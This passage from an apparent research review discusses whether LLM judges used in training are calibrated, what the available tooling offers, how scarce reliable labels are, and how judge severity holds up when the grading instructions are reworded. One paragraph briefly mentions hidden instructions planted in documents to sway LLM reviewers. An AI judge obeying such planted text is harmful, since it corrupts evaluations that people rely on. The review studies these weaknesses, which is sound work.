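Developers who train models with LLM judges publish little about the judges' calibration. Agnihotri and Kapoor write that the reports on DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 describe such judges but do not state whether the judges' scores are calibrated. The Kimi K2 report lists better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work. Agnihotri and Kapoor's company built a competing evaluator, so they have an interest in pointing out the omission.

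Developers who report no calibration results for their judges may still have checked calibration, or they may not need it because of how they use the scores. Kimi K3's judge ranks candidates through a tournament of pairwise comparisons, and if only the winners matter, a strictly increasing recalibration would change nothing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also found no calibration results in the nine public reports they searched, but they were looking for results on the models themselves, not on the judges used in training. Developers can publish such results, as Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did for their preference models in 2022.

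Common training software offers little help with calibrating evaluators. In *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared 14 reinforcement learning frameworks. They credit eight with a way to manage programmatic checks, such as running code against tests, but none with a way to manage learned evaluators, which would include calibrating them. Engineers can add their own tools, and the survey does not cover the largest developers' private systems.

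### Scarce labels and selected cases

In most of these cases, true quality is uncertain. Researchers often judge one peer review by comparing it with another, and the human marks on the Brazilian essays came from practice websites that supplied only one set of scores per essay. Sunkavalli therefore also used American essays marked independently by two trained people. The two markers differed in average severity by about 1 per cent of the scale, while the gap between the most and least severe LLM judges was 15 to 33 per cent. Double marking is expensive, which is one reason people use LLM judges.

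The known cases are also a poor guide to how common manipulation is. The hidden instructions that journalists found were easy to spot, and ICML's organisers say their check may catch only the most careless use of LLMs. Neither count includes people who succeeded without leaving a trace. Zhang and Yang similarly warn that three replacements cannot show how judges change in general.

Few of these studies measured probability calibration and invariance on the same evaluator. Agnihotri and Kapoor did, though on benchmarks and in their own training runs. Besides the calibration errors, they report that showing the options in only one order, rather than averaging over both, lowered the softmax judge's accuracy by 5.4 and 8.8 points on two benchmarks, and their own evaluator's by at most 0.8. *Judging a Review by its Cover* tested rewording but had no outcomes to compare the scores with, and Yang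 and colleagues tested answer order but not confidence. Sunkavalli compared the judges' scores with human marks, not probabilities with outcomes, but also tried a reworded version of the grading instructions. The judges' order from most to least severe was much the same under both versions in Portuguese (rank correlation 0.89), but less so in English (0.56). A severity correction fitted under one wording of the English instructions might therefore fail under another, even with the same judge and essays.
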